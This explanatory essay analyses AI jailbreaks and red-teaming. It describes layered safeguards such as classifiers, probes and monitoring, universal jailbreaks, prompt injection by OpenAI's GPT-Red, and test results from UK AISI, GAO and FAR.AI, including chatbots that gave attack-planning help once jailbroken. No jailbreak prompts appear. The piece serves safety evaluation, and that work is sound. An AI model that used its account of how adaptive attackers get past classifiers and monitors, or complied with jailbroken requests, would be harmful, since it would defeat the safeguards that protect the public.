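# What persistent jailbreaks show about adversarial testing of AI models

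## Jailbreaks, safeguards and red-teaming

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The strongest of them can give help in biology, chemistry and computer security that would be useful to someone planning an attack. Developers try to block that help with safeguards, a term that covers everything standing between a harmful request and a harmful answer. A jailbreak is an input, or a way of writing inputs, that gets a model to give help its developer has tried to block. Red-teaming is deliberately trying to make a system fail, so that people can fix the failures or at least measure them.

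### From a request to an answer

A student might ask a chatbot why oven cleaner is corrosive. The question is harmless, but it is about chemistry, which developers watch closely, so there is some reason for every layer of the safeguards to check it.

The first safeguard is the model's own training. Initial training on an enormous quantity of text gives a model knowledge but no settled habit of refusing requests. Developers add that habit by training the model further on requests paired with the response they want, such as an explanation for a student or a refusal for someone who wants to make a toxin. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models, lists real, synthetic and semi-synthetic examples among the biology training data. After this training, a model still sometimes answers harmful requests and refuses harmless ones. On OpenAI's tests, the flagship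 of the family, GPT-5.6 Sol, responded safely to 94.3% of the most severe biology prompts and avoided a needless refusal on 98.9% of benign ones. Some of those prompts came from red-teaming, so the remaining 5.7% doesn't measure how often the model fails in daily use. Still, someone with many tries would probably get past this safeguard if it were the only one.

Developers run classifiers alongside the main model. These separate models read its inputs, outputs or internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing each word) and block what they classify as harmful. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described a pair they built at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They wrote a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what to allow and what to block. For example, it lists explaining the properties of household chemicals as allowed and purifying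 restricted chemicals as blocked. A language model then generated many examples of both categories, and the team trained the classifiers on them.

The input classifier checks the student's question. The output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it, estimating at every token (a word or piece of a word) whether the finished answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer partway through. An explanation of why strong alkalis damage skin should pass both. Anthropic has since reported that this first generation of classifiers reduced jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

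A classifier that checks only the answer can miss harmful content, because some answers look innocent without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore had one classifier check the whole exchange. This took about 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers, so they added a lightweight screen and passed on only what it flagged, which in one version was about a tenth of all traffic. In the final version, the screen is a linear probe, little more than a weighted sum of activations the main model has already computed. The oven-cleaner question might well trigger such a screen, but the student would never know, because a flag at that stage leads to a further check rather than a refusal. The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

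OpenAI has a similar arrangement. On its two larger GPT-5.6 models, activation classifiers can pause an answer partway through while another check tests whether the content is harmful. A fast topic classifier also scans every conversation for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and sends what it flags to a "safety reasoner", a model trained to classify each response using a taxonomy of threats and block the high-risk ones. On deliberately hard test examples, the combined monitor caught 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity.

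Someone has to choose a threshold for every classifier. In a July 2026 post on its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of benign and low-risk requests that it blocks on purpose so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this margin wider for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers than for earlier models. A developer can nearly always gain some resistance to jailbreaks this way, but it also blocks more people with honest questions.

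The remaining layers act more slowly. Offline monitoring reviews past conversations for patterns that no single message shows. Several hundred probing questions about a controlled toxin form such a pattern, even if the model refused every one. At OpenAI, an account that crosses a risk threshold may go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, and the company can then restrict, suspend or ban it. Developers also widen access for some users. OpenAI gives vetted biologists and security researchers some help that it denies to everyone else.

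Nobody expects any one of these layers to hold by itself. Anthropic uses the security engineers' term "defense in depth", and Sharma and colleagues borrow the image of stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where a hole in one slice usually has solid cheese behind it. This works only if the layers fail on different inputs. In OpenAI's figures for biology, refusal training misses 5.7% of severe prompts and the monitor misses 5.2% of its own test set. If the misses were independent, about 0.3% of dangerous prompts would get past both, though this is only a rough estimate because the test sets differ. But attackers keep what works and build on it, so they end up searching for prompts that get past both layers. OpenAI trains its refusals separately from its classifiers to make the two less likely to fail on the same inputs.

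### One-off and universal jailbreaks

Some jailbreaks work on only one request, so the attacker needs a new method for the next. A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biological weapons, though each tester sets its own threshold for "most". Many methods fall in between. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a rating scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that includes a score for scope. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, a method that works for a single action or target scores zero, and one that carries over to unrelated categories of attack without redesign scores three.

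Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because of what serious misuse requires. Sharma and colleagues give three conditions a model must meet to raise a non-expert to something like expert ability with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Its answers must be reliable, because a novice can't check them. They must cover the vast majority of the questions that come up, because the work has many steps and getting stuck on one may be enough to stop it. They must also be detailed, because general knowledge is already available. A universal jailbreak meets all three conditions, while a trick that yields one good answer and then stops working meets perhaps one.

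OpenAI makes a similar argument about cyberattacks. A serious operation takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and if each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the model's performance suffers and the attacker's cost "increases exponentially". The cost grows exponentially only if a failed jailbreak ends the attempt. Suppose a fresh jailbreak works nine times in ten and the operation has fifty steps. If any failure ends the attempt, the attacker succeeds about once in two hundred tries, and the odds shrink exponentially as steps are added. If the attacker can retry after each failure, the fifty steps take about fifty-six jailbreak attempts, so the failures barely slow the attacker down. Failures hinder the attacker mostly because of monitoring and bans. The case for worrying less about one-off jailbreaks therefore depends a good deal on these slower safeguards, and would be weaker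 for a model that people can run on their own computers, where nobody can ban them.

Under Anthropic's draft severity scale, a single output can raise a jailbreak's rating even if the method behind it is narrow or unreliable. One example is an output that reveals a new and critical flaw in widely used software.

### Who searches, with what access and for how long

People who look for jailbreaks differ in how much of the system they can see. A tester with black-box access sees only what a user sees, while one with grey-box access also sees some of the internals, such as the classifiers' verdicts or the wording of the policy they enforce. Testing time also varies, from minutes to years.

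A developer's own staff have full access to its systems and can test one layer of safeguards with the others switched off. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6, running attack strategies from its internal red-teaming against the model without its other safeguards. But these staff are few and work to a launch deadline. Anthropic says that in the month before it launched Fable 5, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on misuse by moving people from other teams. That number presumably includes people building defences as well as people attacking them.

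For GPT-5.6, four private red-teaming organisations worked under contract for more than a month from 3 June 2026. OpenAI gave them grey-box access: a connection that behaved like the real product, live classifier verdicts, and the safety reasoner's written reasoning. Many such testers return for later launches and reuse their methods, so they accomplish more in a month than newcomers do.

Some governments have institutes that do similar work. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which also had the exact policy wording, tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds and often developed a universal jailbreak within hours. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. An expert jailbroke one in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the other took more than 7 hours and required a new method. The institute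 expects a novice to need far longer.

Testers can also work without the developer's help. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that each chatbot showed some resistance, including refusals and account suspensions, but supplied usable attack-planning information in under 12 hours. GAO ran only a few tests, and MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* notes that the agency accepted Anthropic's point that they could not support comparisons between platforms. FAR.AI, a research organisation, measures how much it costs to break a model's safeguards. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*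 (2026) reports tests of four models under identical conditions, in which Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not break.

Software companies have for years used bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each qualifying failure they report. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of their classifiers through HackerOne, a platform for such programmes, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. They estimate from usage logs that participants spent between 3,200 and 7,400 hours. Cunningham and colleagues report more than 1,700 hours of human red-teaming against their final system. Each effort tested a particular prototype, whereas the HackerOne programme that Anthropic opened for Fable 5 takes reports on a model already in public use.

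Public contests widen the pool further. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs open competitions and uses contestants' attacks in its later tests of other models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts 19 contests and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. That number is hard to compare with the bounty hours, since a conversation may be a single line or take an afternoon.

Automated attacks can run continuously, and a developer can give them whatever access it likes. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The best method it found succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark when the safeguards were at an early stage, and on none after OpenAI added defences. OpenAI says it will continue the search for as long as the model is in use.

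After a model is released, the public also tries to jailbreak it. Ordinary users have only black-box access and usually no training, but they are numerous and have no deadline, and some are very skilled. Soon after Fable 5 came out, Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous hacker, posted screenshots of what the hacker presented as a successful jailbreak. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post showed no jailbreak of the model's safety systems. Such disputes are common after a release because there is no referee and no definition of a jailbreak that both sides accepted beforehand.

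As of its trends report, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* points out that even the most advanced models are vulnerable, and cites a jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to assist with cyberattacks after the model had been through months of chip time and expert attention.

Jailbreaks keep turning up, before release and after it. Does that show that the testing fails, or that the searching works?

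## Two readings of the record and what each predicts

People draw opposite lessons from this record. On the missed-failures reading, jailbreaks that turn up after months of testing show that defenders leave serious failures for others to find. On the convergence reading, they show that searching works, because people find failures, developers fix them, and the next one takes more effort to find. Each reading depends on several steps of argument, some much weaker than others.

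### Missed failures

1. Before release, a developer and the testers it hires search hard for jailbreaks and fix what they find.
2. Other people then find serious jailbreaks in the same system.
3. So a hard search by defenders can end with serious failures still in place.
4. Therefore, when a defender's search finds nothing, that is weak evidence that nothing is there.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a reason to expect this pattern in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wrote that there are a huge number of possible ways to trick a model, and that the only way to learn that a jailbreak exists is to find it by trying. He hoped that researchers who could see inside models might block all jailbreaks systematically. Shortly after he wrote this, Anthropic first deployed its classifiers, which have made jailbreaking much harder but don't provide a way to list the jailbreaks that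 remain.

The most striking evidence for the conclusion comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and related attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. By adapting their attacks to each defence and using a lot of computation, the team got success rates above 90% against most of them.

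However, the original evaluations had mostly used fixed lists of old attacks, or low-effort automated ones that nobody had adapted to the defence. So premise 1 is false in these cases, because the defenders didn't search hard. The result shows that a weak search gives weak evidence, which is useful but not enough to support the argument. The team also attacked each defence separately, while the leading commercial developers use several together.

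Those developers do search hard, but their searches usually find jailbreaks, as UK AISI's quick successes against GPT-5.6 showed. A developer that fixes what such testers find and then releases the model is relying partly on monitoring and later repairs, so a new jailbreak the following month needn't be surprising. It counts against the developer's search only to the extent that the developer believed the search had found every jailbreak.

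Premise 2 depends on the word "serious". When FAR.AI's leaderboard put Gemini 3.1 Pro among the two weakest of four models, Rohin Shah, a director of safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security because not all jailbreaks are equally severe. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), partly supports him. The team counted 231 universal jailbreaks when an expert guided the search on Gemini, but they built all of them from the same 67 components, so the number of distinct weaknesses is probably far smaller. They also didn't check whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. But the jailbreaks are hard to dismiss as trivial, because each had to produce detailed, relevant answers to at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain to be counted.

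The step from 3 to 4 has a different problem. A clean result is weak evidence if the search would often come back clean even with failures present. We can't estimate how often that happens from a list of known misses, because attacks that find nothing don't make news.

FAR.AI's clean result for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came from 1,500 prepared attacks. *Adam Gleave*, AI Frontiers' short biography of FAR.AI's chief executive, says the organisation's red team has found universal jailbreaks in models from every frontier developer. Those jailbreaks may have been in other versions of the models, but they suggest that the leaderboard's search can easily produce a clean result for a model that a more determined effort would break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the clean result as "not a certificate of safety".

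### Convergence

1. Searchers find failures, and developers hear about them.
2. Developers fix the failures they hear about, and the fixes hold.
3. Each new failure takes more effort to find than the last.
4. Therefore enough search leaves few failures that matter.

Gleave, whose job is to break models, supports this reading. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a July 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that he had spent much of his career arguing that attackers had the advantage. For stopping models from giving detailed harmful help over many exchanges, he now thinks that "it's defense dominant with the right technologies".

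He reasons that this kind of attack has to keep working for a long time. An attacker can change an image classifier's output by adding a little noise to a picture, but someone who wants help with a weapon needs the model to understand the request and comply for thousands of words without triggering any of several monitors. Gleave said his team takes weeks to find a universal jailbreak for the best-defended models. He compared such a jailbreak to a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about. An attacker may be able to use it on a few targets without being noticed, but if they use it widely, the developer notices and patches it.

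He also set limits on the claim. Current safeguards probably wouldn't stop a state or a rich criminal gang. They don't solve the problem of dual-use questions, where an honest user and a malicious one need the same answer. And his team has never needed more than a few hours to break a frontier model that people can download and run themselves.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) makes a developer's case for convergence. It describes a model that the company trained to attack its other models, mostly by prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI assistant reads, such as a web page or an email. Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking because the attacker is usually not the user, but the defensive cycle is similar. An early version of GPT‑Red found a new class of attack whose success rate against GPT‑5.1 reached 95% or more. OpenAI used successive versions of GPT‑Red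 to train its later models, and the same class of attack now succeeds less than 10% of the time against GPT‑5.6 Sol.

Premise 1 is still shaky, because a failure can help convergence only if the developer learns of it. In their AI Frontiers article on disclosure, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Gleave report that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete route for reporting a jailbreak.

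On premise 2, the two of them think developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and can sometimes block a whole class from a few examples. Google says such problems need long-term work across disciplines. Both views could be right about different fixes. Timm and colleagues expected developers to have patched the exact prompts that circulate in public, so they rewrote the prompts but kept the underlying mechanisms. The rewritten prompts worked against two of the four models.

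Someone also has to fix the weaknesses that testing finds. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks found with expert guidance in biology fell from ten to zero, while the numbers in the other four domains stayed about the same or rose. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class with an existing defence. That is encouraging, because it suggests developers could fix these weaknesses. But they may not do so without pressure, since two large companies hadn't fully applied the defences even though they were public.

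Premise 3 probably holds for the best-defended models, but the effort needed to find each failure can rise for two reasons. Searchers may have used up the easy failures, or the developer may have added a safeguard that makes every failure harder to find. The jump from minutes to hours between the two systems that UK AISI compared fits either explanation. If the easy failures are running out, further search should remain worthwhile. If a new safeguard caused the rise, the effort may drop again as soon as someone finds a way around it.

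The effort needed to find a successful attack also depends on who is searching. In OpenAI's replica of a public prompt-injection contest, human red-teamers succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 13% of scenarios, while GPT-Red succeeded in 84%. Someone who saw only the human results would probably have thought there were few successful attacks left to find.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only for attackers who lack the resources to find a jailbreak as doing so gets harder. An attacker needs only one that works, however many others the developer has closed.

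### Where the readings agree

Suppose a bounty hunter reports a universal jailbreak three weeks after a model's release, and the developer blocks it the next day. The developer's own search missed the jailbreak, but the search as a whole succeeded because someone friendly found it before an attacker did. Whether this is a defender's failure depends on whether the bounty hunter counts as a defender, and there's a reasonable case for that, since the developer is paying for the work.

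Much of the disagreement arises because the two readings cover different periods. The missed-failures reading is mainly about the system on the day of release, and the convergence reading is about how it changes over the following months. A model could easily have serious jailbreaks on the first day and very few affordable ones six months later. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say both that researchers consistently find jailbreaks and that companies can usually fix them once told.

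The choice between the readings still matters. Repairs after release are no use if the first person to find the jailbreak intends harm, or if the developer has published the model for download and can't recall it. The readings also differ on what is left after a long search. A new team with new tools should find a few jailbreaks that take a lot of work to find if convergence is right, but might find many new ones if it's wrong.

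### Existing, being findable and being ruled out

People on both sides tend to conflate three claims: that some jailbreak exists, that a particular searcher will find one, and that a finite search can certify that none is left. Some arithmetic shows how much these claims differ.

FAR.AI's building blocks can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. Suppose, to invent a number, that 1,000 out of exactly 100 million combinations work on some model. Then jailbreaks certainly exist. But a searcher who tries 1,000 combinations at random has only about a 1% chance of hitting one:

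1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000 ≈ 0.01

An expert whose choices are 100 times more likely to work has about a 63% chance of finding a jailbreak in the same number of tries. So two competent people can test the same model, and one will nearly always report no jailbreak while the other will usually report one.

Certifying that no jailbreak is left would mean trying all 100 million combinations, and even that would cover only the prompts this toolkit can build. FAR.AI left out methods that adapt an attack to the model's replies, though it considers them particularly effective against the most robust models. Certification would also require perfect grading, and FAR.AI's automated graders missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a hand-checked sample. A finite search can instead support a claim about rates or costs, such as FAR.AI's estimate that a universal jailbreak for its two strongest models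 would cost more than $14,000 to find by random search.

Amodei and Gleave disagree less than it seems, because they make separate claims. Amodei argues that testing can't rule out jailbreaks, while Gleave argues that most attackers won't find one or won't be able to use it for long.

### How much another jailbreak should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure what a piece of evidence is worth. Take the odds between two hypotheses and multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is:

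new odds = old odds × P(evidence | missed failures) / P(evidence | convergence)

If the missed-failures reading is right, the probability that someone finds at least one jailbreak after a model's release might be 0.99. If the convergence reading is right, the probability is still high, say 0.90, because that reading allows for occasional jailbreaks that take a lot of effort to find, and a very large number of people are looking. (Both numbers are invented.) The ratio is 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, so after such a find, someone who started at 50% on missed failures should move to about 52%.

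If the cases were independent, ten releases, each followed by a jailbreak, would multiply the odds by about 2.6 and raise the same person's probability to 72%. The true shift is smaller because the cases aren't independent: many of the same people come back with the same methods.

A release that nobody jailbroke would be much stronger evidence. Its probability is 0.10 on the convergence reading and 0.01 on the other, so it would shift the odds tenfold towards convergence. But such a release is unlikely even on the convergence reading, and if no jailbreaks were reported, people might have found some and kept quiet.

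How a jailbreak was found is more informative than the fact that one was found. Suppose an outsider with no special access breaks a model within an hour of release, and that this has a probability of 0.30 under missed failures and 0.05 under convergence. The odds then shift by a factor of six toward missed failures. If the jailbreak instead took a skilled team six weeks, with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.50, the odds shift by a factor of 2.5 toward convergence. Readers can substitute their own probabilities, but only unusual ones would make a headline about another jailbreak count for much, since nearly everyone expected it.

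### Observations that would tell the readings apart

| What to observe | If defenders keep missing serious failures | If search is converging |
|---|---|---|
| Effort per find, for searchers of equal skill | Stays flat or falls | Rises |
| Rediscovery rate: the share of one searcher's failures that another finds independently | Low | High and rising |
| Severity of new finds | As high late in the search as early on | Falls |
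| Recurrence after fixes | Old methods work again with small changes | Fixes also stop the variants |
| Finds by new kinds of searcher | New kinds of failure | Mostly known kinds |

The effort needed to find each failure is the easiest of these measures to misread, because models, safeguards and attack tools all change at once. Tracking it on one unchanged version of a system would give the clearest evidence. If effort rises there, a new safeguard can't be the cause, and the easy failures are probably running out.

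For the rediscovery rate, suppose two independent searchers each find 20 failures. If they have 15 in common, there may not be many more to find, and if they share only one, there are probably a great many. This inference requires independent searches, because two people who learned from the same forums will find some of the same failures however many exist. Timm and colleagues found that expert-guided and random search were strong and weak in the same places, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten pairings of model and domain. They concluded that the expert had sharpened attacks on known weak points and had not uncovered new kinds. This apparent convergence is weak evidence about what someone with a different toolkit would find, because both searches drew on the same building blocks and the correlation concerns whole domains, not individual jailbreaks.

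Measuring severity requires a scale that developers share, and most domains don't have one. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that his team reported what it considered a high-severity universal jailbreak to one developer, which said it wasn't on the roadmap, while another developer treated the same kind of output as a top-priority emergency. Average severity can also mislead, because a single late find that gave real help with a pathogen would weaken the case for convergence more than fifty minor ones.

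To measure recurrence, testers would have to rework jailbreaks that a developer has blocked and try them some months after the block. A low success rate would be little reassurance if attackers could keep retrying.

The evidence on new searchers has shifted. In the GPT-4 era, OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* reported that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. GPT-Red has since found a new class of attack that did work, and OpenAI says that scaling up its training kept revealing threats that could break existing models. This favours the missed-failures reading, although it comes from one company's account of its own tool and concerns prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. A better test for jailbreaks would be to give a heavily searched model to a team with unfamiliar methods and count how many of the jailbreaks it finds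 belong to no known class.

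## What expert testers found before release

Before a model is released, several teams with different methods often attack it. UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025, when it published its trends report, though it may not have tested the safeguards of all of them. It found universal jailbreaks in every system it attacked, and the answers they produced were about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

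The time each search took is more informative about the quality of the defences than the attacker's perfect score, which reveals little because a system that held for a day and one that held for a minute both count as broken.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

UK AISI reported how long an expert red-teamer took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in each of the two systems. A universal jailbreak here means one that got the system to comply with a high share of the requests its developer had trained it not to answer. The search took 10 minutes on one system and just over 7 hours on the other, which the institute gives as roughly 40 times longer. The two jailbreaks performed about equally well.

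The forty-fold rise in half a year comes from comparing only two systems, so it may not reflect rapid progress. In the same report, two recent models from different providers needed very different amounts of expert time in the same category, biological misuse. Comparing a model from a weakly defended provider with a later one from a strongly defended provider would show a steep rise even if neither provider had improved. UK AISI didn't name the two systems, so readers can't rule this out.

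The two times also cover different kinds of work. The expert broke the weaker system with a weakness that other people had already published, and the 10 minutes don't include the time those people spent finding it. So the ratio compares the time needed to reuse a jailbreak with the time needed to invent one. If somebody published the seven-hour method, the next attacker might need only minutes, at least until the developer blocked it.

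Then there is luck. In the simplest model of a search, the expert has the same chance of success in every minute. The time that one search takes is then a poor guide to the average, because a lucky searcher finishes early and an unlucky one takes several times as long. With one search per system, the 90% confidence interval for the true ratio of average times runs from

42 ÷ 19 ≈ 2 to 42 × 19 ≈ 800

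(The 19 comes from the model, in which the ratio of the two search times, each divided by its own average, falls between 1/19 and 19 nine times in ten.) So luck alone probably doesn't explain the difference, but the true ratio could be anywhere from two to several hundred. The model is crude, especially for the first system, where the expert barely had to search.

UK AISI thinks some safeguards have improved a lot, and credits the extra layers that several companies have added. But it saw much less progress for some developers, for downloadable models, and for harmful requests outside biology, where it often found jailbreaks far more easily. Some systems answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

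UK AISI found only a weak relationship between models' capability and their robustness to attack, so defences may not improve by themselves as models become more capable. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a standard test of difficult science questions, with how well they withstood attacks collected in a public contest on AI agents. The R² was 0.097, which means that a straight line relating capability to robustness would account for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. The contest measured how often attacks succeeded on average rather than how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, so the result may not carry over exactly to expert testing. A plausible reason for the weak relationship is that a more capable model may understand a disguised request that a weaker monitoring model can't read.

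The institute concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort developers put into defence. If so, the convergence reading needs qualifying, because searching for flaws makes a model safer only where someone keeps fixing them, and a newer model isn't necessarily harder to break than an older one.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

The main cases from 2026 concern cybersecurity. UK AISI reported finding a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI says that every round of testing on GPT-5.6 found universal cyber jailbreaks. UK AISI often needed only hours to find them. Some let the model carry out long tasks by itself, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits (working attacks on those flaws). They also appeared to preserve the model's performance on public benchmarks of offensive hacking, which matters because a confused model is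 of little use to an attacker.

The 2026 times can't show that progress has stalled, even though they don't suggest an upward trend when compared with the earlier 7 hours. The 7 hours were for biology, and cybersecurity is probably harder to defend because so much legitimate security work resembles an attack. UK AISI says more generally that categories with fewer benign uses may be easier to protect. The earlier pair of times also couldn't show how fast progress was.

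OpenAI's own automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used as much computing as one A100 chip could do in about 80 years. OpenAI tested the best method from that search on CyberGym, a benchmark in which the attacker has to keep evading the safeguards for hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The jailbreak therefore barely reduced the model's ability, so the safeguards caused the much lower success rates with blocking on, which were 10.0% at first and later zero.

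OpenAI used the attack to decide which defences to add, then ran the same attack against those defences. That zero shows that the repair worked on the attack it was meant for, but it's weak evidence about attacks the search hadn't found. UK AISI kept finding such attacks, including in rounds that followed OpenAI's repairs. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

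This is fairly good evidence for the missed-failures reading, because one search ran for a very long time and people using other methods still found serious failures in hours. The main reason for caution is that UK AISI's testers had information that real attackers wouldn't have. OpenAI says some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model, and that it aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort. We can't tell from the GPT-5.6 results whether an outsider would need weeks to find what well-informed experts found in a few hours.

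### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's search was broader and much more uniform. Timm and colleagues tested public models in the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026. Their work therefore isn't pre-release testing, but it covers some of the same models. They sent each model 1,000 attacks that a program assembled at random from their building blocks, and 500 that one experienced red-teamer assembled from the same blocks. The red-teamer relied on general experience of what tends to work and didn't tailor the attacks to any model.

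The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain had 72 requests. Half were technical requests for information with little legitimate use, which outside specialists had reviewed, and half stated their harmful purpose more openly. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team worked in three stages:

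1. They tried each attack on 8 requests per domain and kept it for that domain if it succeeded on at least 4.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests and again required success on at least half.
3. They ran what was left on all 72, where the 75% pass mark for a universal jailbreak meant 54 requests.

An attack that succeeds on exactly 75% of requests would fail the first stage only about 3% of the time, so this shortcut probably missed few universal jailbreaks. Even with the shortcut, the team ran several hundred thousand prompts, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

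| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 1.8% and 46%. The expert's general knowledge therefore made an attack roughly 12 times as likely to be a universal jailbreak on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini. That knowledge produced no universal jailbreaks on the two strongest models, and there were none on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, two slightly older models from the same companies.

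Results varied as much by domain as by developer. None of the expert's 385 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 was universal in biology, which fits UK AISI's finding that biology is usually the best defended domain. But FAR.AI's automated graders also performed worst in biology, missing 33% of the successful jailbreaks that people had identified by hand. If such misses were spread evenly, an attack that truly worked on every biology request would score only 67% and wouldn't count as universal. Grader errors can't fully explain this result, since the same method found biology jailbreaks on the previous Grok, but they make the absence of universal jailbreaks weaker evidence of strong defenses in biology than it would be in other domains. In cybersecurity, the graders missed 11.4%, so an attack that truly worked on about 85% of requests or more should still have counted as universal.

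### Different results on GPT-5.6 Sol

| Search of GPT-5.6 | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own | More than 700,000 GPU hours of automated search | Best method solved 10.0% of tasks, then none after new defences |
| Four private red teams | Human and automated testing for more than a month | Reported failures, which OpenAI mitigated before launch |
| UK AISI | Expert testing over several rounds | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round |
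| Timm and colleagues | 1,500 prepared attacks on the released GPT-5.6 Sol | No universal jailbreak in any domain |

The last two rows conflict most in cybersecurity, which both teams tested. Grading errors probably don't explain the conflict, since FAR.AI's graders were most reliable there. Settings don't explain it either, because FAR.AI ran its first screen of GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium level of reasoning, and models are generally easier to jailbreak at lower levels.

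The most likely explanation is that FAR.AI's attacks couldn't adapt. Its program sent each prompt, sometimes followed by a scripted message, and then moved on regardless of the model's reply. A human expert reads the refusal, guesses which safeguard caused it and changes the next attempt. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because of their cost, and they say that fixed attacks tend to plateau against the most robust models. UK AISI's testers could also see how the safeguards were reacting. According to OpenAI, the institute used insights into a system's design to create attacks in earlier work on the company's biosecurity safeguards.

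The two teams also tested the model on different tasks. FAR.AI graded answers to single requests in a chat, with no tools, while some of UK AISI's jailbreaks worked on long tasks that the model carried out in steps. A safeguard could easily be better at detecting harm in a single answer than in a hundred steps that each look like ordinary programming.

Timing may also partly explain why the two searches found no jailbreaks in common. FAR.AI tested the released model, after OpenAI had worked to block the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, and it could hardly rediscover any that were already blocked. The rediscovery rate of zero is therefore only weak evidence that many failures remain.

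The results split the same way for GPT-5.5, where UK AISI succeeded after six hours and FAR.AI's attacks found nothing. This makes it less likely that those repairs alone explain the disagreement over GPT-5.6. FAR.AI's method seems good at separating weakly defended models from strongly defended ones, but not much use for measuring how strong the strong ones are.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how GPT-5.6 Sol handled a fixed set of attack prompts with every safeguard except its own training switched off. It refused 10.3% of the prompts in the most severe biology category and 59.0% of those in cybersecurity. These numbers exaggerate the model's weakness, because OpenAI had its attacker models write the prompts specifically to beat GPT models. But they suggest that the classifiers and monitors were a large part of why GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks. FAR.AI tested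 the whole system through the ordinary developer API, so its result can't show how much each layer contributed.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

The same card shows a large improvement in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, released in September 2026. Astra refused 98.2% of the severe biology prompts and 91.5% of the cyber ones. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model whose output OpenAI had kept out of the training data, so Astra hadn't simply learned to recognise one attacker's style. OpenAI also reports improvement against attackers that adapt over several turns.

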